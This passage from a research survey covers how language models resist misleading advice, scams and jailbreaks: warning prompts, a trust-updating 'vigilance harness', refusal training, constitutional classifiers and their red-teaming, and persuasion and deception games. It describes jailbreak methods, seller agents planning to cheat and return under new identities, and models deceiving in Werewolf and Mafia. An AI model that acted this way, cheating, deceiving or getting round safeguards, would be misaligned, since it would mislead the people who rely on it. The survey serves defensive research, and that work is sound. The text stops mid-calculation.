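The effect of short warnings supports this idea, since a sentence can remind a model to check but can't teach it much about fraud. In *ScamWorld*, a note that some websites might be scams reduced deception by 24 points in the three models tested, eliminating most of it, while completed tasks on legitimate sites fell by only 3 points. An instruction to hold on to correct answers also gave GPT-4o-mini most of the benefit of resistance training.

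Warnings don't always work. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), web agents received definitions of dark patterns and warnings about them, but some described a design as deceptive and then found a reason to go along with it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models that a retrieved text was untrusted and they shouldn't rely on the answer it suggested. With the warning, they followed the suggestion less often, whether it came from a professor or from the writer's dog, but the suggestion still influenced them.

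Training can build a more lasting habit. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models requests based on a false premise, such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand and generic drug names almost perfectly, but GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests.

The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models to refuse 300 such requests about common drugs. On cancer drugs left out of training, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100% and Llama-3-8B's from 30% to 99%. The improvement also extended to requests about singers, writers with pen names, and places with two names. This is encouraging evidence that the training transfers to new topics, but because every request treated two names for one thing as two things, it doesn't show transfer to new tactics.

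After training, the models also refused too many reasonable requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20, and Llama-3-8B with 12. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) trains models only on misleading guidance but also tests them on good guidance, to see whether they learned to check guidance or just to refuse it.

The scam experiment is evidence against a general habit of checking. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 23% of cases involving payments but in fewer than 1% involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found an even wider spread when users asked openly available models for harmful help. The models recognised the harm and gave guidance anyway in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. If training produced these differences, a model's tendency to act on its own judgement can be as narrow as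 its knowledge of a tactic.

### The vigilance harness

Instead of training the habit, a developer can build the check into the software that runs the agent. Robinson and colleagues call their version a vigilance harness. The model first reduces the advice to a plain plan, such as "go to page 28", and then rates the plan from −1 to +1. The harness uses that rating, v, to update its trust in the adviser, T:

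new T ≈ T + α × v × T × (1 − T)

The step size α sets how quickly trust changes, and the last two factors make the changes smaller as trust gets close to 0 or 1. The harness then compares trust with τ, the model's own competence, which the researchers set from its success rate without advice:

if new T > τ, follow the advice

otherwise, ignore the advice and choose alone

Suppose that trust starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.5 and the model's competence is 0.7. The adviser recommends a plan that the model rates at 0.5:

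new T ≈ 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.56

Trust of 0.56 is below 0.7, so the agent ignores the advice even though it thinks the plan is fairly good. Two more plans with the same rating raise trust to about 0.62 and 0.68, and a fourth takes it above 0.7. If the model had rated the first plan at −0.5, trust would have fallen to 0.44.

Like the prompt-injection defences that restrict an agent's sources, the harness doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so a new tactic shouldn't defeat it unless the tactic also makes a bad plan look good. This works when the advice is a choice from a short list of options. But removing the adviser's reasons can also remove information the model needs to recognise good advice.

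### Gains and costs

Under malicious advice, the harness raised success by 36.4 points, twice as much as the warning. Under good advice, the harness lowered it by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6. The table compares the resulting success rates with those of agents that had no adviser. The last column assumes that half of all advisers are malicious:

| Protection | Bad advice | Good advice | Average |
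|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| No adviser at all | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

Agents with the harness did about as well as agents that never saw any advice. The harness prevented nearly all the damage from bad advice, but it also removed most of the benefit of good advice. With the harness, good advice added only 2.7 points to what the agents achieved alone. By these averages, using advice without the harness is best if fewer than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and ignoring all advice is best if more than about 39% are. Between those figures, the harness is best, but by very little.

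The models' ability to tell good advice from bad is still mostly unused, because the harness uses each rating to decide how far to trust the adviser, not whether to accept that particular plan. This is clearest when τ is 0.2. Starting trust is then high enough for the agent to follow nearly all advice, and success under malicious advice falls to 1.4%, even though the models rate most of that advice as bad. A rule that also rejected any plan with a negative rating might do better, but the study didn't test one.

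The threshold τ also has to suit the task. Success under malicious advice was 53.1% with τ set to 0.5, compared with 66.9% when τ matched the model's measured competence. An agent facing an unfamiliar kind of task won't know its own success rate, so it would have to guess the threshold.

The harness also depends on accurate ratings. When the researchers tried it on the puzzle game Sokoban, models rated bad moves less negatively than in the other tasks, and the warning protected them better than the harness did. Checking carried over to Sokoban because the software enforced it, but the models judged the moves less well.

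These figures come from only four download problems, ten listing problems and ten code problems. GPT-5 was the only adviser, and it was either always helpful or always malicious. A real adviser could be helpful until the agent trusted it, then start giving bad advice. In the worked example, ten good plans would raise trust above 0.9, and the agent would then follow six or seven plans rated −0.5 before trust fell below 0.7.

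Models can come up with this strategy themselves. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), seller agents traded in a market where only their reputation protected buyers. Nobody had told them to cheat, but every seller planned to do so near the end, when a bad review could no longer hurt it. Nearly two-thirds also planned to return under a new identity. That would work less well against the harness, because a new adviser has to earn trust from the start. Robinson and colleagues didn't train an adviser to beat the harness, so it isn't known how well the harness would work against one that builds trust first.

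## How safety training holds up against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training is meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Developers pay people to attempt jailbreaks, so defences against them, unlike the vigilance harness, regularly face deliberate attacks. The attacker wants an action rather than a change of belief, which limits what one can learn from jailbreaks about persuasion in general.

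### Mismatched generalization

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned from raw text. In refusal training, they fine-tune it on such requests paired with refusals, or use reinforcement learning in which people or other models judge its replies. They also use red teaming, in which people attack the model to find weaknesses, and then train the model on those weaknesses.

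In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an influential explanation of why safety training often failed to stop jailbreaks. A model learns many languages and formats from raw text and can follow instructions in most of them, but safety training covers far fewer. Outside that range, the model may understand a harmful request and be able to carry it out, but not have learned to refuse it. They called this mismatched generalization.

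"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in early 2023. Its attacks succeeded on all 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, and on more than 96% of all the requests tested. The companies had used requests like these to guide their safety training, so the models failed on familiar topics when the requests were written in a form they hadn't been trained on.

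When a jailbreak puts a request in a new format, the model's ability to follow instructions generalizes to that format, but its habit of refusing doesn't. This is the clearest evidence of the asymmetry because the same model learned both behaviors. Most other evidence compares a persuader with a target, and the two can differ in many other ways.

But the skill that generalizes here is the target's own ability to understand requests, which an attacker can exploit without being good at persuasion. The comparison is also unequal, since a model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it. If refusals fail to generalize only because safety training was too narrow, broader training should fix the problem.

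Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would close the gap between what a model learns and what its safety training covers, because a larger model also learns more things that the training may miss. They argued for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which the goal of refusing conflicts with that of following instructions. Adding safety training data for unfamiliar formats wouldn't remove that conflict.

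### Reasoning about a written policy

One way to close the gap is to train the model to use its general abilities to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before it answers. A model that can work out what an unfamiliar request means could then apply the policy to it.

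The developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. They then give it safety-related requests together with the relevant part of the policy, and it writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. The developers delete the policy from the prompts of the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on them, so it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that checks answers against the policy.

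OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o and other models of the time both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that look harmful, so it wasn't simply refusing more often. However, o1 was also a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of reasoning. OpenAI also reported strong generalization to unfamiliar situations, but its announcement gave no figures.

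*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that some unsafe behaviour survives this training and traced it back to the model as it was beforehand. The paper used this finding to make the model's replies safer as they are generated.

Safety reasoning can also fail to transfer between languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment with a multilingual model of 1.5 billion parameters and about 1,000 training examples. The model's safety outside English depended on translating both the requests and the reasoning in those examples. This is another case of mismatched generalization, here in a defence meant to prevent it, though a larger model might transfer the reasoning without needing it translated.

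A model that reasons about a policy can still give too much weight to how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 refused a request with an obviously malicious purpose but fully answered a request for the same information that could have had a legitimate purpose. Safe-completion training keeps the written policy but adds a middle option between complying and refusing, which is to give general guidance without usable detail. The decision then depends on the content of the reply rather than the apparent purpose of the request. An attacker can't disguise that content as easily if the reply is to remain useful.

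### Good behaviour learned in one field

Some recent results contradict the idea that safety training only affects behavior in situations similar to its examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models at OpenAI identically for 95% of the compute. For the remaining 5%, one model continued training on ordinary data, while the other trained on conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and caution.

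The model evidently applied what it learned from health training to other fields. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 rose by 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically significant. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations from many fields and tested how easily a prompt could worsen its answers. Without such a prompt, it averaged 0.455 on five health evaluations, compared with 0.395 for a model with ordinary training. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its score by 0.119 and the ordinary model's by 0.251. An instruction to act as a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09. The training made the model more resistant to bad instructions while leaving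 it just as responsive to good ones. Resist-only training did not do both in the persuasion experiments.

The improvement depended on the kind of reward. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the evaluations they checked. However, the adviser prompts were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for one that would defeat the trained model. Health was also one of the training topics, so that test provides little evidence about resistance on new topics.

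### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also place the defence outside the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers at Anthropic to read a model's conversations and block harmful ones. The training begins with a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes what to block and what to allow. For example, the classifiers should block help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry.

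A model without refusal training writes requests that cover the rules, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Programs then translate and reword these examples and apply known jailbreaks to them, and a model invents further attacks. The training data also includes a large pool of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifiers learn what not to block. One classifier judges requests, while the other judges the reply as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway through.

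Developers can address mismatched generalization by training on a wider range of examples. When they think of a new danger, they can add a rule and generate examples of it without waiting for someone to attempt an attack. Checking replies should also help with unfamiliar attacks, since very different requests may be attempts to get the same harmful answer.

The researchers tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field.

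None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. No report had fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and no participant got them for more than six across all their reports. Many of the best results came from exploiting how the researchers graded answers, so these figures may overstate the harm.

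Universal jailbreaks matter because a dangerous project usually has many steps. An attacker has an easier task than the defender when one success is enough, but not when every step requires a correct answer. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, as the best participant's record suggests, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

The prototype achieved this partly by being far too strict, much like the bank customer who hangs up on every caller. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service.

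Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it on attacks prepared in advance. The model's ordinary safety training blocked 14% of them, and the classifiers raised this to 95%. The test included 5,681 attempts using techniques and changes of form that the researchers had kept out of the data augmentation. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

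The 14% figure suggests that mismatched generalization was still a serious problem for ordinary refusal training in early 2025. The 95% figure is good evidence that a defence can transfer to new tactics and formats if its training is varied enough. In separate experiments, classifiers usually improved when their training data included more kinds of transformation, which fits the view that narrow training caused much of the problem. However, the 95% figure doesn't show transfer to new topics, because every attempt concerned chemical weapons, which the training had covered. General traffic is also an easy test of false refusals, which increased more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions.

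Testing with prepared attacks can also overstate how well a defence works. Many published defences that looked almost perfect against prepared attacks have failed against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### The second generation of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red teaming of the Anthropic design found two classes of attack that got past the earlier classifiers. Both exploited the use of separate classifiers for the request and the reply. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the request and reply together.

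That worked better but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, a lighter classifier first checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the guarded model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

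Each system faced paid attackers with eight questions. The table counts a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Computing means the extra cost of the classifiers, with the previous generation set at 100:

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
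| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. It took them 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability, and none of them found a method that worked on all eight questions. The refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but only slightly below that of the previous-generation system in the table, which is the closer comparison.

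The cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that robustness improved. If the final version had been no more robust than the previous generation, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Assuming each query had the same independent chance of success, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests.

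A bounty programme can miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether such experts also broke the final version.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kinds that had worked against the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The researchers warn that future attacks may do less damage to the model's abilities.

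These tests come closer to measuring resistance to a new persuader than most experiments on argument do. The human attackers could see what failed and try something else, as the adversaries in Go did through training. The original classifiers didn't generalize to some of their attacks, and restoring the protection took a new design. But the defenders didn't have to start from nothing, because the new system used the same kind of rules and synthetic examples.

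### Model size, adversarial training and thinking time

Developers can use more computing power to defend a model, and attackers can use more to attack it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of both in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam, where it is clear whether an attack has made a right answer wrong.

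Model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

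Adversarial training was much more dependable. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process.

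The researchers then changed the attack. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one, whatever their size. When the researchers moved the attacking text a short distance from its usual place at the end of the input, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When they moved the text to the very beginning, no model resisted reliably.

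To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results follow roughly straight lines, which correspond to:

attack computing needed = k × (defence computing)^s

The slope s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, doubling the compute used for adversarial training would increase the compute an attacker needs by only 41%. The slope was even lower when the attack was new to the model. But k grew with model size, so attacks on larger models took more compute for the same amount of defence. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

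The formula mostly concerns how much effort each side's task takes. The part relevant to transfer is its lower slope for new attacks, which shows that defences lose some of their value but doesn't compare that loss with an attacker's.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs, since attacks that succeed equally often against two models can require very different amounts. Across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger models gained more protection against some types of attack than others.

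Extra computing power can help either the defender or the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zaremba and colleagues in which giving a model more time to reason before answering made attacks on it less successful. It also cites work in which using more computing power to write attacks made them more successful. A test that gives extra computing power only to the defender will therefore make the defence look better than it would against an attacker with the same amount.

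### When one side is more capable

Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the outcome of a jailbreak attempt depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target. They used more than 600 pairs of models, after removing the attackers' tendency to refuse to take part. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using methods modelled on human red-teamers' methods.

More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, the collection of specialist questions, with a correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were also harder to break. The researchers expressed the difference between an attacker with score a and a target with score t as:

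gap = log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(t ÷ (1 − t))

An attacker that scores 73% has a gap of about +1 against a target that scores 50%, and with the scores reversed the gap is −1. If S is the attack's success rate, the usual relationship was close to:

log(S ÷ (1 − S)) = 1.73 × gap + a constant

Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplied the odds of a successful attack by e^1.73, or about 5.6. When the target was far ahead, with a gap below −3.5, attacks succeeded at most 20% of the time.

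This fits the view, put forward on AI safety forums, that an equally capable defender should be able to recognise manipulation. Among these models, resistance tended to increase with general ability. Ability may not have caused the resistance, though, because newer models are usually both more capable and more thoroughly trained for safety. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that ability and safety training work together. Size didn't reliably protect their classifiers, but among chat models that already had safety training, larger ones were consistently more robust.

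Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues think specific choices in safety training were responsible. The Llama 2 models among them also tend to refuse harmless requests, so some of their resistance may come from strictness rather than good judgement. Later Llama models followed the general pattern, so a developer can lose extra robustness from one generation to the next.

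Attacking models' scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted their success better than their scores in science and mathematics did. This may mean that understanding people helps a model get past another model's refusals. But capable models do well in nearly every subject, and multiple-choice questions about psychology don't measure persuasion directly.

The curve also leaves out special training in attack, which could make a weak model much more dangerous than its general ability suggests. However, Panfilov and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models trained to break one target often did poorly against newer ones. Those results, like the Go adversaries' poor results against other programs, count against the idea that skill at influencing always carries over.

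### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Wei and colleagues called for defences as sophisticated as the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a related mathematical proof that some models can't be made safe by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message until someone has done a certain amount of computing. Making a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a long series of steps that nobody is known to be able to shorten. Write T for the time needed to solve the puzzle. The theorem concerns cases in which:

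filter's running time ≪ T ≤ model's running time

The model has time to uncover the hidden request and act on it, while the filter can't even tell that there is one. To the filter, the harmful prompts look exactly like innocent ones:

P(filter accepts a harmful prompt) ≈ P(filter accepts an innocent prompt)

In signal detection theory terms, the filter's d′ is close to zero, meaning it can barely distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. A stricter filter would reject innocent prompts about as often as harmful ones. More training wouldn't help, because the filter doesn't have enough time to compute the difference.

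The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Most importantly, the proof uses a model built for the purpose, and the theorem doesn't show that any existing model behaves like it.

Ball and colleagues give practical reasons for the assumption about speed. A filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and its developer would also have to make sure the filter was safe. They accept that their model is contrived, but point out that some weaknesses in cryptography seemed just as artificial until thieves used them. In 2016, thieves used one such weakness in Ethereum, a system for digital contracts, to steal more than $60 million.

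They also proved that filters on replies can fail, even when the filter runs for longer than the model. The result applies only when it is hard to determine whether a reply is harmful, as with a complex business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. It matters less for a classifier that looks for weapons recipes, because an expert can recognise those as harmful.

Anthropic's final system avoids one of the theorem's assumptions because its probe reads the guarded model's internal activations. A probe could in principle detect a hidden request once the model had uncovered it, but the theorem leaves open whether this would work. The theorem supports the claim that influencing can be easier than resisting when the attacker can rely on the target's greater computing power, but it has no bearing on how well either skill transfers after training.

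### Refusing a request and judging an argument

When defending a model against jailbreaks, developers can decide beforehand what it shouldn't do. A classifier can then block instructions for making a nerve agent without assessing the user's reasons for wanting them. The target of an argument lacks this advantage because no one can list every false conclusion in advance.

A successful jailbreak doesn't have to change what the model believes. The models in *Unpredictable Safety* sometimes helped with requests they recognised as harmful. Training can also affect one kind of resistance without affecting the other, as training against sycophancy did in Gautam and colleagues' experiment. So a model that withstands thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts might still abandon a correct answer about physics when a user repeats a false claim.

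Jailbreaks provide direct evidence about one part of resistance, keeping to a sound course of action under pressure. Varied training and written rules have protected models against many unfamiliar attacks. To test resistance to argument, researchers could adapt Anthropic's method for testing its classifiers. They could pay people to talk a finished model out of correct answers and record how long it takes them to find the first reliable method. Other participants could offer the model good corrections to see whether it still accepts them.

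## Whether the models that persuade best also resist best

Developers may not need to train resistance separately if it improves along with persuasive skill. A model that reasons better should write stronger arguments and also find more flaws in other people's, so any gap between the two skills might close by itself as models improve.

Five studies tested the same models as both persuaders and targets, with conflicting results. The best persuaders were among the hardest models to persuade in some studies but gave way most easily in others.

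### Models that do well in both roles

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had models argue in pairs, with each model taking both roles. The target first rates its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely opposed) to 5 (completely in support). The persuader then gets one attempt to change its mind in the short version of the test, and up to four in the long version. The claims were 961 debatable ones, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers from TruthfulQA. Each conversation gets a score:

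if agreement rises: change ÷ (5 − starting rating)

if agreement falls: change ÷ (starting rating − 1)

A target that moves from 2 to 4 scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and one that moves from 3 to 2 scores −0.5. A model's average score as persuader measures its persuasive skill, and its average as target measures how easily others persuade it.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, and both did 30% better than Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false answers than Llama, so models that persuade equally well can differ greatly in resistance. In a later round with newer models, the reasoning model o4-mini was both the best persuader on debatable claims and the hardest to persuade, and it also resisted false answers well. A common cause of persuasiveness and resistance would produce results like o4-mini's, but this is only one model.

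The ranking of models by how well they persuade barely changed with the type of claim or the length of the conversation, while the ranking by how well they resist persuasion changed a good deal. On debatable claims, GPT-4o was the hardest model to persuade with one argument, but in longer conversations it was persuaded more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Llama's ratings may overstate how easily it was persuaded. When Llama argued with itself over whether swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, the target ended up "completely supporting" the claim because the claim could be a humorous way to teach children about nutrition. Bozdag and colleagues checked for such cases by asking models to choose a position on the claim exactly as stated. On false answers, Llama's choice matched its rating 69% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. The gap in resistance between the two models may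 therefore be smaller than the ratings suggest.

### What reasoning adds

Some models can answer with or without writing out their thinking first. Comparing the two modes of one model shows the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models, because size and training stay the same. *Reasoning or Rambling?* made this comparison on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

Thinking made targets more resistant. They adopted the persuader's wrong answer 3.4 percentage points less often when they saw only its argument, and 10.4 points less often when they also saw the thinking behind it.

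For persuaders, thinking before writing had no consistent benefit. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate by 8.7 points and Qwen3-32B's by 2.4, and raised Hunyuan-7B's by 1.7. What did help was sending the thinking to the target along with the argument, which raised success by 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the thinking with other text:

| What the persuader sent | Targets that adopted the wrong answer |
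|---|---|
| Argument only | 46.3% |
| Argument and its own thinking | 65.8% |
| Argument and meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Argument and random tokens | 61.6% |
| Argument and its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Argument and another model's thinking | 32.4% |

Real thinking added 19.5 points, padding of the same length added 16.0, and repeating the conclusion added more than either. Most of the gain from thinking therefore came from length. Longer messages persuaded the targets more easily, and a persuader can exploit this without reasoning well. Content still mattered somewhat, since adding another model's thinking, which could contradict the argument, made the argument less convincing.

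General ability followed the same pattern. Models with lower scores in mathematics were easier to persuade, but a persuader's score made little difference to its success. This is evidence against the view that improvements in general ability make models more persuasive without making them more resistant. But every target started with the right answer, so the experiment can't distinguish better judgment of arguments from greater stubbornness.

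### Where the best persuaders gave way most

In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) found signs that more persuasive models are easier to persuade. Nine open models with up to about 14 billion parameters played characters, such as a German metalworker and a Ghanaian fisherman, and discussed propaganda claims. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini, which ranked first and third in persuasiveness, were the easiest to persuade. Roy suggests that flexible reasoning might make a model both inventive in argument and open to the arguments of others.

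The full rankings don't support this very well. Llama-3.1-8B came second in persuasion and third in resistance. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two skills is −0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Without Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini it is +0.43, so the negative correlation depends on those two models.

The way Roy measures persuasion is a bigger problem. Each target answers five questions about a claim before and after reading the argument. Write P for its answers before, Q for its answers after, and M for the average of the two. The persuasion score is:

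D = ½ × Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q log(Q ÷ M)

D is 0 if the answers stay the same and grows as they move apart. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it, so a target that starts to believe propaganda gets the same score as one that stops believing it. The persuaders could also argue against the claim, so a target that heard a good rebuttal and rightly rejected the propaganda more firmly would count as easily persuaded.

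The models differed much more as targets than as persuaders. Average scores for targets ranged from about 0.04 to 0.25, while the best persuader's average was only about 26% higher than the weakest Qwen model's.

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) found the same contrast in eight models. In 100 dilemmas where neither of two actions was clearly right, one model tried to change another's choice in a short conversation. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their choice in almost half of the dilemmas, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. Susceptibility varied far more between models than persuasive ability did, and neither size nor developer clearly predicted susceptibility.

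If models are almost equally persuasive, small chance variations can change their ranking. A correlation between that ranking and resistance will then be unreliable, even if the models really differ in resistance.

In Ju and colleagues' experiment with false facts, the best persuader and the best resister were different models. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade, but the small open models Falcon and Qwen were more persuasive. Falcon was also easy to persuade. The third open model, Llama, argued poorly, which Ju and colleagues attribute to its safety training. Its low score may therefore reflect reluctance more than a lack of skill.

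Ju and colleagues then trained the three open models to persuade and tested them with twelve prompts, one for each of eleven persuasive styles and one that left the style open. Averaged over the prompts, success rose by 4.5 points for Llama and 1.6 for Falcon, but fell by 1.5 for Qwen. Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, changed by less than half a point. The researchers didn't report whether the training also affected how well the models resisted persuasion.

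### How the tests could produce the conflict

The studies define failure to resist differently. A model that gives up the right answer to a factual question has made a mistake, which knowing more about the subject helps to prevent, but a model that changes its mind about lab-grown meat or a moral dilemma may have heard a good argument. In one pair of models that Huang and colleagues tested, the target's choices shifted by an average of 0.06 on dilemmas with a clear answer and 0.49 on ambiguous ones. So a model can seem resistant in a test about facts and easily swayed in a test about opinions without being inconsistent.

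Whether persuasion and resistance appear to go together also depends on the range of models tested. If reasoning ability improves both skills, its effect will show up in both when the models range from very weak to very strong. Differences in training can hide that effect when the models are similar in ability.

This fits several of the results. Panfilov and colleagues used a wide range of models in their jailbreak tests, and the more capable ones were both better attackers and harder targets. Roy's models were all small. Robinson and colleagues tested six models that were about equally good at their tasks, and found no clear link between task success and resistance to bad advice.

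The choice of opponents can also change which model ranks first. For example, Falcon would have gained on Qwen if more of the targets had been easy to persuade. Different tests of persuasion rank the same models differently, so whether persuasion scores correlate with resistance may depend on the test.

### Games of hidden roles

Social deduction games seem to offer a cleaner comparison, because some players have to lie and the others have to catch them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such game, Among Us, in which most players are Crewmates with tasks to complete and a few are Impostors who try to eliminate them without being found out. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject.

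According to *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a version of the game for language models that ranks them separately on deceiving and on detecting deception. Separate rankings can show whether the best liars are also the best detectives, but not whether lying is improving faster than detection. If every model became a better liar and no better at catching lies, both rankings could stay the same. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that all the players in this version are models, so it doesn't measure how well models deceive people.

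Early results suggested that models had become good liars. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites O'Gara's 2023 study of a similar game, in which stronger models deceived better, mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo tried to identify the mafia members from the transcripts and was less accurate on the games between models. GPT-4o may have lied better than the people did, but people may also leave clues that GPT-4-Turbo detects more easily.

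*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scored both lying and lie detection in the same 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. Two players are Werewolves, who know each other and eliminate another player every night. Four are ordinary Villagers. The Seer learns one player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect one player. Each day, the players debate and can vote to exile someone. The Werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

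The Werewolves won 70 games and the Villagers' side won 10, with no winner in the other 20. This looks like a triumph of lying over detection, but the rules strongly favour the Werewolves. Suppose that the players exile someone at random every day, and that the Seer and the Doctor do nothing. On the first day there are seven players left, two of them Werewolves. If the players happen to exile a Werewolf, their chance of later exiling the other one in time is 7/15. If they exile someone else, their chance of getting both is 2/15. Then:

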